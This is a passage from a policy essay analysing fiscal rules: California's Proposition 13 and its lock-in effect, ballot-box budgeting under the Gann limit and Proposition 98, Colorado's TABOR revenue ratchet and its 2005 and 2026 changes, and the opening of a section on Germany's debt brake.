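Suppose that a house sold for $100,000 in 1980, and that the identical house next door sells for $900,000 in 2026. These prices are made up and imply growth of 4.9% a year. The typical tax rate, including the extra amounts, is 1.1%, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-035* (2026). The table assumes that the assessed value rises by the full 2% every year, which slightly overstates the 1980 buyer's bill because inflation has sometimes been below 2%. The last column shows the tax that would be due on either house if the assessor used its market value each year.

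| Year | Owner since 1980 | Buyer in 2026 | Either house, taxed at market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $1,100 | – | $1,100 |
| 1990 | $1,341 | – | $1,774 |
| 2000 | $1,635 | – | $2,859 |
| 2010 | $1,992 | – | $4,610 |
| 2020 | $2,429 | – | $7,433 |
| 2026 | $2,735 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| 2027 | $2,790 | $10,098 | $10,384 |
| 2028 | $2,846 | $10,300 | $10,892 |
| 2029 | $2,903 | $10,506 | $11,425 |
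| 2030 | $2,961 | $10,716 | $11,984 |

In 2026 the new buyer pays 3.6 times as much as the neighbour for an identical house and the same local services. Both bills then grow by 2% a year, so the gap in dollars keeps widening. From 1980 to 2026, the neighbour's bills total about $84,500, compared with about $189,800 if the house had been taxed at market value.

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, compares a family that bought in 1995 with one that bought the identical house next door last year, and puts the newcomers' property tax at 2.7 times their neighbours'. *The Lock-in Effect of California's Proposition 13*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, repeats figures that the investor Warren Buffett gave in 2003. He paid about $14,400 a year in property tax on a $500,000 home in Nebraska and $2,264 on a $4 million home in California.

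### Why owners come to defend the rule

In the example, the older owner saves $433 in 1990, $2,618 in 2010 and $7,165 in 2026. Someone who hardly cared about the rule after ten years has a strong reason to care after forty. The owner would also lose the saving by moving, since selling the house and buying an identical one next door would raise the yearly bill by $7,165. Economists call this disincentive to move the lock-in effect.

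Recent buyers haven't had time to build up a saving like that, but they have another reason to defend the rule. Buyers consider the whole cost of owning a house, so a low yearly tax lets them bid more and raises the price. Coven, Golder and colleagues (2026), in *Property Taxes and Housing Allocation Under Financial Constraints*, measured this in North Carolina, where counties revalue property in different years. A one-percentage-point rise in the property tax rate reduced house prices by 22.6%. In their model of California, raising the average rate from 0.8% of market value to the 2% charged in Texas lowers the average house price from $500,000 to $437,000. A couple who bought at the higher price have paid for low taxes in advance, and they would lose $63,000 if the state raised the rate.

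The economist Gordon Tullock described this problem in 1975 in an article called *The Transitional Gains Trap*. When a city limits the number of taxis, for example, fares rise and the first licence holders make unusually large profits. When they retire, they sell their licences at a price that reflects all the extra profit a buyer can expect. The next drivers therefore earn only an ordinary living, while passengers still pay too much. But if the city abolished the limit, drivers who bought their licences at the going price would lose their savings. They will therefore fight to keep the limit, even though it doesn't make them richer.

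Proposition 13 fits this description only in part. The low tax rate works like the taxi licence, since its value went to people who owned houses in 1978 and later buyers have paid for it in the purchase price. The limit on assessed value works differently, because an owner can't sell the accumulated saving to a buyer, whose assessment starts again at the purchase price. Long-standing owners are better off each year, which gives them more to defend than Tullock's second-generation drivers have. They are also harder to buy out, because a city could compensate taxi drivers with a single payment for the licence, but a long-standing owner would want to be paid for a saving that grows every year and has no fixed end.

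Later amendments each dealt with a real complaint, but they also gave more people a personal interest in keeping the rule. Propositions 60 (1986) and 90 (1988) let owners aged 55 or over take their old assessed value with them to a home of equal or lower price. *Unjust Legacy* (Hahnel, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2022), a critical report for the Opportunity Institute, describes two more, which let parents (from 1986) and grandparents (from 1996) pass on a property with its low valuation, so that even heirs who had never bought a house benefited from the rule.

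The people who would gain from reform are mostly future buyers. Some are children and some live in other states, so they can't vote in California. Others are renters who can vote but may not know whether they will ever buy. None of them gets a bill showing what the rule costs them, whereas an owner can easily work out the saving. A renter who does buy then has a price to protect. In the California figures that Coven and colleagues use, 31% of households aged 25 to 34 own their home, against 69% of those aged 65 to 74. The Hoover Institution calls the beneficiaries "concentrated, attentive, and numerous". This combination is unusually strong, because most interest groups are either small and well informed or large and inattentive.

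Stephanie Nordlinger, who had recently bought a house in Los Angeles, took the complaint to court, arguing that taxing her far more than her neighbours violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Nordlinger v. Hahn* (1992), partly because the state could legitimately want "local neighborhood preservation, continuity, and stability". The Court also accepted that existing owners had relied on the rule in a way that a new buyer, who knows the tax before signing, had not. Owners' reliance on the rule therefore helped it survive in court, as well as making it hard to change politically.

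### Do people really move less?

Wasi and White (2005), in *Property Tax Limitations and Mobility*, compared how long people stayed in their homes in California and in other states between 1970 and 2000. The average stay of Californian owners grew by 0.66 years, or 6%, relative to the other states. Other changes in California over those thirty years could explain the difference, and Californian renters also began to stay longer, which Wasi and White attribute to rent control. Their better evidence is that the effect grew with the size of the tax saving. The average stay rose by 0.25 years in inland cities such as Fresno, where savings were smallest, by one year in Los Angeles, and by about two years in the San Francisco Bay Area.

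Ferreira found a neater test in the rule that homeowners could keep the saving when they moved only if they were 55 or over. People aged 54 and 55 are otherwise very alike, so a sudden jump in moving at 55 is probably due to the tax. Using detailed records from the 1990 census, he found that 55-year-old homeowners moved about 25% more often than 54-year-olds. There was no such jump among Californian renters in 1990, Texan homeowners in 1990, or Californian homeowners in 1980, before the rule existed. Californian homeowners who had recently moved at 55 also paid 15% less property tax than those who had moved at 54. The Legislative Analyst's Office found a jump of around 20% in 2014 data.

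This is good evidence that the tax affects when people move, but weaker evidence about how many never move, because some of the 55-year-olds had only waited a year or two. The share of all Californian properties sold each year fell from 16% in 1977–78 to 5% in 2014–15, but an ageing population and rising prices explain some of that fall. Together, the studies suggest that the effect is modest on average but large in the most expensive areas.

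### Who gets the housing

Staying longer matters most if it keeps other people out. Coven and colleagues built a model in which households of different ages earn, save, rent, buy and leave bequests, and house prices adjust. In this model, raising the tax rate to Texas's level increased ownership by only 0.3 percentage points among people aged 25 to 44, while reducing it by 6.2 points among those over 65 and by 2.1 points overall. Lower prices helped young buyers with the down payment, but the higher yearly tax put others off.

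In the experiment closest to Proposition 13, they left the tax rate alone and limited increases in assessed value to 2% a year. Homeownership fell by 3.9 percentage points among people aged 25 to 34 and rose by 4.8 points among those aged 75 or over. This suggests that the limit keeps more young people from owning than the low rate does, and that a reformer could achieve more by changing the limit than by raising everyone's tax.

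The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results have changed a great deal between versions. Coven, Golder and colleagues (2025) reported in a June 2025 draft that Texan tax rates would raise ownership by six points overall and by eight points among the young. The gain for the young has since nearly vanished, and the overall gain has become a loss. The model also compares long-run outcomes under each tax, leaving out the losses that current owners would suffer if the tax rose unexpectedly. Tullock's argument depends on those losses, so the model offers some evidence on whether reform would be worthwhile in the long run but very little on why it doesn't happen.

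### Unequal bills and local budgets

The Legislative Analyst's Office looked at Bay Area homeowners aged 45 to 55 with incomes of $80,000 to $90,000 and homes worth $575,000 to $625,000. Their property tax in 2014 ranged from $1,350 to $7,500. The office also found that homeowners' tax savings from Proposition 13 are roughly proportional to the value of their homes at every income level. Because richer households own more homes and more expensive ones, about two thirds of the savings go to households with incomes above $80,000, in a state where the median was $61,000.

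Local governments replaced much of the lost revenue with taxes they could still raise. Property tax fell from over 90% of cities' and counties' own tax revenue to less than two thirds, while revenue from sales, hotel and utility taxes grew more than sixfold after inflation. Even so, cities and counties collected about $640 per person in taxes in 2014–15, down from $790 in 1977–78. Total revenue per person for all local governments, including fees and charges, grew by 36% between 1977 and 2013, compared with 69% in the rest of the country.

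Some of the new charges fall on people building or buying new homes. A city can charge developers an impact fee, meant to cover the public costs of a new building, without asking voters. A parcel tax, which is a flat tax on each plot of land, needs two thirds of the vote. In 2014 the median impact fee was roughly $5,000 per housing permit in cities that had passed a parcel tax and over $12,000 in cities that had not. Newcomers can therefore pay for Proposition 13 through impact fees as well as through their property taxes.

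Critics also make claims that go beyond the evidence. Hahnel and colleagues argue that commercial owners pay a shrinking share of the tax and homeowners a growing one. Homeowners' share rose from about 34% in 1979–80 to 37% in 2015–16, but the Legislative Analyst's Office found that homes and commercial buildings changed hands at similar rates, and it attributes the rise partly to faster growth in the number of homes. The Hoover Institution says the measure leads cities to favour shops, which bring in sales tax, over housing. The Analyst's Office compared 73 pairs of similar cities and found little sign of this in zoning or building permits over the previous decade, although some cities offered retailers tax breaks or cheap land.

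### The defenders' case

The best argument for Proposition 13 is that it has worked as promised. The buyer in the example knows in 2026 that the bill on assessed value can't go above about $12,070 in 2036 at the same tax rate, however much the house is worth by then. A retired owner's income doesn't go up when the neighbours' houses sell for more, and the owner can't spend the home's higher value without selling or borrowing. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, named after the man who led the 1978 campaign, says homeowners support the law because it stops them from being taxed out of their homes.

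The association also argues that the measure is good for local governments. When house prices fall, most assessed values don't have to, because they were already well below market value. In the example, a 30% drop would leave the older house worth $630,000, still far above its assessed value of about $249,000. The association calls this "recession insurance". It notes that total assessed value grew by 4.08% across the state for 2026–27, and that Los Angeles County's total has risen for sixteen years in a row despite wildfires. It also argues that the measure has not left local government short of money, since California ranks 18th of the 50 states in property tax collected per person. On schools, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association's *Prop 13 report from legislative analyst elicits mixed reactions* says that California spent 30% more per pupil after inflation than just before 1978. Hahnel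 and colleagues reply that spending is still below the national average, especially after adjusting for the cost of living.

The argument that Proposition 13 stabilizes revenue is only half right. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that assessed values became steadier after 1978. But local revenue was about equally steady before, because officials lowered tax rates when property values rose and raised them when values fell. In both periods, yearly revenue growth usually stayed within three percentage points of its average, which was 5% before the measure and 3% after it. The limit on assessed values does protect revenue under the fixed 1% rate, but the fixed rate also stopped officials from adjusting rates to keep revenue steady. Owners may still prefer the new system because, by Ferreira's account, officials in the mid-1970s were unwilling to cut rates as values soared, so homeowners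 went without protection when they most needed it.

Some economic modelling also supports the defenders. In the model by Coven and colleagues, adding the limit on assessed value makes the average household better off by the equivalent of 0.23% of its spending, even though tax revenue falls by 19%. Raising the tax to 2% makes the average household about 1% worse off. Both results depend heavily on how much people value public services. The model assumes that residents value a dollar of services at 46 cents. If they valued it at a full dollar, the higher tax would make the average household 1.4% better off. Much of the disagreement over Proposition 13 is about this value, and better data on moving won't settle it.

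The association says that two thirds of voters consistently tell pollsters Proposition 13 is a good thing, though it names no poll. The Hoover Institution, which describes its drawbacks at length, also calls the measure one of the most popular policies in the history of Californian polling. TaxProf Blog, a site for American tax lawyers, reports that more than ten other states have passed bills to restrain property taxes since early 2025, and that North Carolina, Wyoming, Florida and Oklahoma put limits or rollbacks on their November 2026 ballots.

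### Attempts to change it

The most serious recent attempt was Proposition 15, in 2020. It would have taxed large commercial properties at market value and left homes alone, an approach known as a split roll. Voters rejected it by 52% to 48%. Since homeowners' bills were not at stake, Tullock's trap can't be the whole explanation. Long-term commercial owners did have a large tax advantage to defend. In Los Angeles County in 2015, a typical commercial owner who had held a property for twenty years or longer paid $0.87 per square foot in property tax, compared with $2.69 for a new owner. Some homeowners may also have feared that their own taxes would be raised next.

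On the same ballot, just over 51% of voters approved Proposition 19, which did take something away from beneficiaries. Heirs could now keep a low assessed value only if they lived in the inherited property. But the measure also made it easier for older owners to take their assessed value with them when they moved, so one group of beneficiaries gained as another lost. Proposition 19 is probably a better model for reformers than Proposition 15, although it left the 1% rate and the 2% limit unchanged.

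For local special taxes, by contrast, courts have created an exception to the two-thirds vote. In *California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a constitutional rule on the election date for taxes imposed by local governments did not apply to taxes that citizens propose by initiative. Lower courts then applied the same reasoning to the two-thirds vote. Since then, a special tax that a city council puts on the ballot has needed two thirds of the vote, while the same tax needs only a simple majority of the same voters if citizens collect signatures for it.

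In 2024, opponents of the two-thirds vote tried to loosen it with Proposition 5, which would have cut the vote needed for local housing and infrastructure bonds to 55%. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposition 5 ballot measure to make it easier to fund affordable housing* (2024) reported that dozens of earlier local bond measures had won more than 55% of the vote but less than two thirds. Voters rejected the proposal.

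Two years later the defenders tried to close the bypass. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association first proposed an initiative that would have restored the two-thirds vote and cancelled existing taxes that didn't comply. A separate proposal from the legislature would have required any initiative that raises a voting threshold to meet that threshold itself. Both sides withdrew their measures in a deal with the governor in June 2026, according to *Tax Measure Amending the California Constitution on the November Ballot* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen. Proposition 43 replaced them. It would have required a two-thirds vote for citizen-proposed special taxes from January 2027 and left existing taxes alone.

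The legislature put Proposition 43 on the ballot by votes of 35 to 1 in the Senate and 68 to 2 in the Assembly, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prop 43*. Supporters said it would restore the protections of Proposition 13. Opponents, including the firefighters' and teachers' unions, argued that it would let just over a third of voters overrule everyone else. Voters rejected it in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told Jefferson Public Radio's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) that people had worried about "minority rule" and disliked rules that "seem to be tilted in one direction".

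Yet voters had refused to remove such a rule in 2024, when they rejected a lower threshold for bonds. They then rejected a higher threshold for citizens' taxes, so they seem to have been cautious about any change rather than settled in their view of supermajorities. The 2026 result did not mean that voters had turned against tax limits either, since 51.3% of them approved a ban on wealth taxes on the same ballot. The two-thirds vote may also be easier to attack than the limit on assessed value because it pays nobody directly. An owner can calculate what the 2% limit is worth, but can only guess at the taxes that a higher threshold might prevent.

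Both sides keep making new proposals. One from early 2026 would exempt most homeowners aged 60 or over from property tax on their main home. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects it to cost schools and local governments $12 billion to $20 billion a year at first. Another proposal would bring back the split roll but exempt commercial properties worth less than $2 million, according to the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Is California ready for a Proposition 13 overhaul?* (2026). Neither was among the tax questions on the November ballot.

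### Can a rule be a mistake if voters keep choosing it?

Proposition 13 gave owners the bills it promised, so the question is whether it also did harm that its authors had not accepted. Both sides can agree on much of the evidence for harm, since the Legislative Analyst's report shows unequal bills and some lock-in, and the Jarvis association itself called that report "(mostly) objective". It is harder to say whether the authors had accepted this harm. Anyone reading the text in 1978 could have predicted unequal bills, because it resets a property's taxable value at each sale. But the size of the gap depended on decades of rising house prices, which few people could have predicted.

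The measure also stayed in force because most voters wanted it, or at least preferred it to the alternatives on offer. Proposition 15 needed only a simple majority and fell a few points short. Under Levinson and Sachs's definition, a rule that a present majority supports is not entrenched. One reply is that part of the support exists because the rule has been paying people for decades. Another is that the people it harms most are missing from the electorate, but every electorate leaves out children and future residents, and that doesn't make all popular laws mistakes. The first reply is stronger, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong either, since people also come to support good programmes, such as public pensions, because they depend on them.

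On this evidence, Proposition 13 belongs among the disputed cases. Its clearer fault is that it was much broader than the problem its advocates described. They spoke of elderly and low-income people losing their homes, but the measure gave the same protection to every owner of every kind of property, including offices and second homes. Texas offers special exemptions to homeowners aged 65 or over, and many local governments elsewhere limit sudden tax increases for older or poorer residents. Similar relief in California would have addressed much of the 1978 complaint, and far fewer people would now have a reason to resist changing it.

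## Counting the rules already fixed: budgeting by ballot in California and Colorado

Besides limiting property tax, Proposition 13 required two thirds of both houses of the California legislature to approve any increase in state taxes. Over the next twelve years voters also capped state spending, guaranteed the schools a share of it, and then loosened the cap. Each measure had an understandable purpose, but nobody was responsible for how they would work together. Critics call this ballot-box budgeting, because voters decide in separate measures what a legislature would normally weigh together in one yearly budget. Anyone drafting a new rule therefore has to check it against the rules already in force, since a limit that is harmless on its own may do harm alongside a spending guarantee.

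### How California's rules accumulated

California's two-thirds vote requirement for the budget dates from a 1933 constitutional amendment. After Proposition 13 passed in 1978, 14 of the 40 senators or 27 of the 80 Assembly members could block both the budget and any tax to pay for it.

In November 1979 more than 74% of Californian voters supported the Gann limit, named after Paul Gann, who had co-written Proposition 13. It held the growth of tax-funded spending to inflation and population growth. New and Slivinski (2005), in *Dispelling the Myths*, a Cato Institute paper in favour of such limits, describe what followed. The legislature raised more money from non-tax sources, which the limit didn't cover. In 1987 tax receipts went over the limit anyway, and the state returned $1.1 billion to taxpayers. Teachers' unions thought the schools should have had a share, and in 1988 they won Proposition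 98, which guaranteed school funding. The guarantee squeezed other programmes, so in 1990 the transport lobby won Proposition 111, which exempted fuel taxes from the Gann limit and let the limit grow with income per person instead of inflation.

New and Slivinski say this change made the limit virtually meaningless, and blame it for the 48% rise in state spending during Governor Gray Davis's first three years, just before a $38 billion shortfall. Calling the limit virtually meaningless was premature, since a boom in capital gains pushed revenue up against it again around 2021.

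In most years, Proposition 98 guarantees schools and community colleges the larger of two amounts. One is a fixed share, roughly 40%, of the general fund, which pays for most state services. The other is the previous year's funding, adjusted for attendance and growth in income per person. Since 1990 a less generous formula has applied when revenue is weak. The legislature can suspend the guarantee for a year by a two-thirds vote, but it has to bring funding back up later. In 2014 voters also approved a reserve rule that sets aside 1.5% of general fund revenue each year for savings and debt, and more when capital gains are high.

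### Where an extra dollar goes

Suppose the state collects one more dollar of ordinary tax than it expected. The table shows, in cents, how that dollar is divided under these rules, leaving out the special treatment of capital gains.

| Situation | Schools and colleges | Reserve and debt | Returned to taxpayers | Left for the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School guarantee set by the fixed share | 40 | 1.5 | 0 | 58.5 |
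| School guarantee set by attendance and income | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Fixed share applies, and revenue is above the Gann limit | 90 | 1.5 | 50 | −41.5 |

The last row shows a conflict between the rules. The state must split any excess over the Gann limit, measured over two years, between taxpayers and schools. But each dollar of that excess has already raised the school guarantee by 40 cents, so the state owes more than it has received and has to cut something else. In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office put the combined claims at about $1.60 for each extra dollar. The legislature can avoid this by spending the money on things the limit exempts, such as buildings, so the limit influences what the state buys.

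The legislature cannot freely spend all of the 58.5 cents in the first row either. The state has to pay interest on its debts, contribute to pensions, and meet federal conditions for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Ballot measures did not create those commitments, which is one reason people disagree so much about how far voters have limited the legislature's choices.

### Late budgets, IOUs and Matsusaka's estimate

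Critics usually charge that California's voters paralysed the state by locking in spending while making taxes almost impossible to raise. Their best evidence is the summer of 2009. Revenue had collapsed in the recession, legislators could not agree on how to close the gap, and in July the state controller began paying some bills with IOUs. By September the state had issued about 450,000 of them, worth $2.6 billion. The following year's budget arrived a record 100 days into the fiscal year.

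In *Direct Democracy and Fiscal Gridlock* (2005), the economist John Matsusaka added up the spending that initiatives required in California's 2003–04 budget and found that it came to at most about 32% of appropriations, most of it for schools under Proposition 98. He treated this as a ceiling because the legislature would have spent much of that money on schools anyway. California already had a large school system before Proposition 98 passed in 1988. Initiatives therefore changed total spending by far less than a third, and the claim that they had taken over the budget was wrong, at least for that year.

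His estimate doesn't rule out two kinds of harm. It describes the average dollar, but a legislature in a crisis argues over the last few dollars, which formulas and limits affect most. It also doesn't measure delay. The two-thirds requirement for passing a budget fixed no spending, but it let a minority of legislators hold up the state's payments.

The Hoover Institution points to a slower effect. Because any new tax needed the votes of two thirds of the legislature, California came to depend more on its existing income tax, whose receipts could grow in good years without a vote. Those receipts rise and fall sharply with the incomes of the rich, so this dependence probably made the recessions of 2001 and 2008 harder on the budget, though most other states lost revenue in them too.

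### The partial correction of 2010

In November 2010 voters passed Proposition 25, which let the legislature adopt a budget by simple majority and stopped legislators' pay for each day they missed the deadline. Taxes still required a two-thirds vote, and on the same ballot voters passed Proposition 26, which extended that requirement to some charges the state had been treating as fees.

The long delays stopped after Proposition 25, most likely because the majority party no longer had to make concessions to win a few votes from the minority, although the economy was also recovering. But raising taxes still took a two-thirds vote in the legislature, so in 2012 Governor Jerry Brown took his tax increase on high incomes to the voters as an initiative, which needed only a simple majority. This again put a budget decision on the ballot, and the resulting tax came with its own expiry date and promises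 to schools.

### Colorado's limit and its ratchet

Colorado put its main limits into a single constitutional amendment, the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, usually called TABOR. Douglas Bruce, an anti-tax activist, wrote it, and it passed in 1992 with more than 53% of the vote after two of his earlier proposals had failed. It requires voters' approval for new taxes, higher tax rates and long-term government debt. It also limits how much revenue the state and each local government may keep. The limit may grow each year by Denver-area inflation plus population growth, according to *The TABOR Revenue Limit* (Ramey, 2022), a memo by the legislature's nonpartisan staff. Governments must refund anything above the limit unless voters let them keep the money.

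The problem was that each year's limit grew from the previous year's limit or actual revenue, whichever was lower. When a recession cut revenue, the limit fell with it and then grew from the lower level. People called this the ratchet.

The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars. Inflation and population growth together total 4% a year, and a recession cuts revenue by a tenth in the second year.

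| Year | Revenue | Limit with the ratchet | Refund due | Limit without the ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 10.40 | 0 | 10.40 |
| 3 | 9.80 | 9.36 | 0.44 | 10.82 |
| 4 | 10.80 | 9.73 | 1.07 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 10.12 | 1.38 | 11.70 |
| 6 | 12.10 | 10.53 | 1.57 | 12.17 |

Revenue has nearly recovered by the sixth year, but the state can keep only $10.53 billion. Without the ratchet, it would owe no refund. The limit is 13.5% lower than it would have been, and the gap never closes because both limits grow at the same rate from then on. Another recession would widen the gap.

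Colorado went through something very similar. Revenue under the limit fell from $8.88 billion in fiscal 2001 to $7.71 billion in fiscal 2003. New and Slivinski argue that the ratchet did not cause the budget cuts of those years, since revenue was below the limit and the state had less money to spend. They are right about the recession, as the second row of the table shows, but the ratchet did its damage in the recovery. By their own figures, revenue went over the limit again in fiscal 2005, when the state collected $8.49 billion. Colorado therefore owed taxpayers refunds in a year when it collected less than it had in fiscal 2001, even before adjusting for inflation and population growth.

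### Suspending the limit for five years

In 2005 Governor Bill Owens and state legislators agreed on a package to put to the voters. Voters passed Referendum C and rejected its companion, Referendum D, according to *Understanding Referendum C*, a sympathetic account from the Bell Policy Center. Referendum C let the state keep all its revenue from fiscal 2006 through fiscal 2010. The center, which is critical of TABOR, estimates that the legislature would otherwise have had to cut $2 billion from the budget over roughly that period.

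The more lasting change was to the formula. From fiscal 2011 the state's cap started from the highest revenue of the five years, which was fiscal 2008's, and grew with inflation and population regardless of actual revenue. In the next recession, according to Ramey's memo, the old limit fell two years in a row while the new cap kept rising. By fiscal 2023 the state had kept $33.75 billion that it would otherwise have had to refund, assuming that voters and legislators would have taken no other action. New and Slivinski had warned that the measure would permanently enlarge the state, and they were right that the change would be permanent.

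Referendum C did not change the amendment's text. It is an ordinary statute that uses TABOR's own provision for voter-approved exceptions, so the ratchet is still in the constitution and still applies to local governments whose voters have not approved exceptions of their own. The ratchet comes closest of anything in TABOR to meeting the test for a mistake. Owens professed support for TABOR and still wanted it suspended, and Colorado's voters agreed to change the formula permanently. But people who wanted a steadily smaller state would not have counted a falling limit as harm, and the rest of the amendment remains disputed.

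The state had also found a way around TABOR, which exempts "enterprises", meaning government-owned businesses that charge for a service and get no more than a tenth of their revenue from state and local governments. Colorado has since given that status to its public universities, its lottery, its parks service and its unemployment insurance, among others. The state must lower its limit to match when an existing programme becomes an enterprise, but not when it creates a new one. In 2020 voters passed a measure requiring voter approval for any new state enterprise expected to collect more than $100 million in its first five years. Holden (2016), who defends TABOR, counts nearly 60% of the state budget as exempt.

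### Two other Colorado rules that made it worse

Amendment 23, which voters passed in 2000, required spending per pupil to rise by inflation plus one percentage point every year until 2011. A recession began soon afterwards. New and Slivinski calculate that the spending covered by the amendment rose by $818 million between fiscal 2001 and 2006, while revenue, including the money set aside for schools, fell by $226 million between fiscal 2001 and 2005. They blame Amendment 23 for the squeeze, while critics of TABOR blame TABOR. The squeeze would have been less severe if either rule had been absent, because TABOR limited how much revenue the state could keep and Amendment 23 fixed how much of it had to go to schools.

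The Gallagher Amendment of 1982 kept homes at about 45% of Colorado's taxable property value, so when house prices rose faster than business property, the legislature had to reduce the percentage of a home's value that counted for tax. If house prices doubled around Denver and the statewide percentage fell by half to compensate, the taxable value of every house in a rural county with unchanged prices would be halved too. Before 1992 the county could have raised its tax rate to make up the difference, but TABOR required it to ask its voters first. The statewide percentage could fall by formula, but raising it again also took a statewide vote. It fell from 21% in the 1980s to 7.15%.

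Voters repealed the Gallagher Amendment in November 2020, with about 57% in favour, and the percentage of a home's value subject to tax stayed where it was. When assessors revalued homes in 2023, after a steep rise in prices, owners' bills jumped because repeal had removed a bad formula without replacing the protection it gave them. The legislature then had to cut the percentages itself and add new limits on the growth of local property taxes.

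### What voters changed in November 2026

Both states voted on several fiscal rules in November 2026. The percentages here are press counts from that month, not certified results.

| Measure | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 2 | Raises the ceiling on the state reserve from 10% to 20% of general fund revenue and requires more saving in good years | Passed |
| California Proposition 3 | Makes the 2012 tax rates on high incomes permanent | Passed |
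| California Proposition 40 | One-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |
| California Proposition 41 | Counts revenue from new state taxes towards the Gann limit and requires audits of programmes funded by special taxes | Rejected |
| California Proposition 42 | Bans new state taxes on personal property other than real estate, and most retroactive taxes | Passed, 51.3% to 48.7% |
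| Colorado Proposition NN | Raises TABOR's cap by $4.6 billion | Passed, 57% to 43% |
| Colorado Amendment 87 | Repeals TABOR's requirement of a single income tax rate and introduces six rates | Passed, 51.7% to 48.3% |

The reserve ceiling in Proposition 2 is written into the constitution, so changing it took a statewide vote even though the change had little organised opposition. Proposition 3 removed the expiry date on higher income tax rates, which voters had adopted as a temporary measure in 2012 and extended in 2016. The rates would have lapsed in 2031. Marsden (2026), in *5 states vote for major changes to income tax*, reports that they affect about the top 2% of taxpayers. The money goes to schools and community colleges.

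A health workers' union proposed Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, to replace federal healthcare money. Opponents backed two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, each written to cancel the tax if it passed with fewer votes than the rival. They relied on a rule in California's constitution that when two successful measures conflict, the one with more "yes" votes prevails. According to 10News, Proposition 41 would also have blocked the tax by invalidating new state taxes whose revenue fell outside the Gann limit, the state spending limit that voters had adopted 47 years earlier.

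WPXI's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that a committee opposing the tax and supporting Proposition 42 raised more than $333 million, including large gifts from technology billionaires. Supporters of Proposition 40, the tax measure, raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Proposition 40 failed in its own vote, so the tax did not need to be cancelled.

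Proposition 42 passed all the same. Its sponsors put it on the ballot as a "poison pill" against one tax (Los Angeles Times, *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets*, 2026), but it now bars a whole class of taxes. Before the vote, the legislature could have passed a wealth tax with two thirds of each house. Now it can't do so without going to the voters. The union says it may try again in 2028. Its next initiative would have to undo Proposition 42 as well as impose the tax, but that is a small extra burden, since one constitutional amendment could do both by simple majority. Proposition 42 mainly binds legislators, who did not write any of the three measures.

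Colorado's voters loosened their limit by approving Proposition NN, which raises next year's cap from about $21 billion to about $25 billion. This should end refunds for the foreseeable future, according to CBS News' *Colorado voters approve Proposition NN, sending TABOR refunds to schools*. The Common Sense Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the measure, calculated that the new cap would have exceeded actual revenue in every year since the current limit took effect. The cap remains, much as the Gann limit did after 1990, and may begin to matter again in a boom. Proposition NN also requires that for ten years the first $200 million go to reimbursing local governments for tax breaks for older homeowners, with the rest divided between schools and children's programmes. But these requirements are in a statute, which the legislature can amend.

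Amendment 87 was closer, and a procedural detail probably saved it. Since 2016, most amendments to Colorado's constitution have needed 55% of the vote. As Woodruff points out in *Supporters of Colorado's graduated income tax measure celebrate victory*, this one needed only a simple majority because it only removed constitutional language and put the new rates in an ordinary law. It won 51.7%, so it would have failed if its drafters had written the rates into the constitution. Voters had already rejected graduated income taxes in 2013 and 2018, so the drafters had reason to be careful.

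### The case for budgeting by ballot

Voters who support these rules often say they don't trust legislators with the money, and on this view a rule that frustrates the legislature is working. New and Slivinski argue that spending limits passed by legislatures are mostly weak, because few politicians want to restrain themselves, and that refunds make the price of government visible. A Coloradan who votes to let the state keep a surplus knows they are giving up a refund. Every year from 1993 to 1999, the state ballot carried a proposal to raise taxes or spend above the limit, and voters rejected them all. Holden adds that TABOR does not forbid growth, since spending and taxes can rise faster whenever voters consent.

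The votes of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Brandon Castillo, a Californian campaign strategist, told Jefferson Public Radio that voters will pay more when they believe in the cause and think the money is "actually going to that place". Colorado's voters released billions of dollars but specified how the money should be used, as they had in 2005. People who distrust a legislature can reasonably prefer to earmark money rather than let legislators decide how to spend it.

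However, each earmark adds to the list of things the legislature can't adjust. Distrust is a good reason to make politicians ask voters before they raise a tax, but it doesn't justify letting a recession permanently lower Colorado's limit or letting a dollar in Sacramento create $1.60 of obligations. Voters were never asked to approve either outcome in those terms.

The evidence on services is weaker than critics suggest. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2006) reports that between 1992 and 2001 Colorado fell from 35th to 49th among the states in school spending as a share of personal income, and from 23rd to 45th in access to prenatal care. But Colorado's economy boomed in the late 1990s, and when incomes grow quickly, school spending can rise and still shrink as a share of them. The fall in prenatal care is harder to discount, though the rankings don't show how much of it TABOR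 caused.

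## Writing the exceptions in advance: Germany's debt brake

Colorado's revenue limit made no allowance for recessions, and voters had to suspend it after thirteen years. Germany's debt brake has exceptions for recessions and emergencies, and they worked during the pandemic. But it had none for large, long-term needs, such as rearming an army or rebuilding a railway. German governments tried to pay for some of these with leftover emergency loans until the Federal Constitutional Court stopped them in 2023. In 2025 parliament amended the constitution to allow far more borrowing than the brake was meant to permit.

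### The rule of 2009

The debt brake replaced a weaker limit, under which governments could generally borrow only to pay for investment. According to the Bundesbank's *Sound public finances, stronger investment* (2025), a reform proposal by Germany's central bank, legislators defined investment broadly, gave themselves wide exceptions, and didn't have to check at the end of the year whether they had kept to the limit. Government debt rose for decades as a share of GDP, the country's yearly output. The financial crisis was about to add a great deal more, and in 2009 two thirds of both chambers voted for a stricter rule. It had four main parts:

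- The federal government may run a structural deficit of no more than 0.35% of GDP. The structural deficit is what remains of the deficit after removing the effects of the business cycle.
- When the economy is weak, the government may borrow more than this. When the economy is strong, it has to borrow less.
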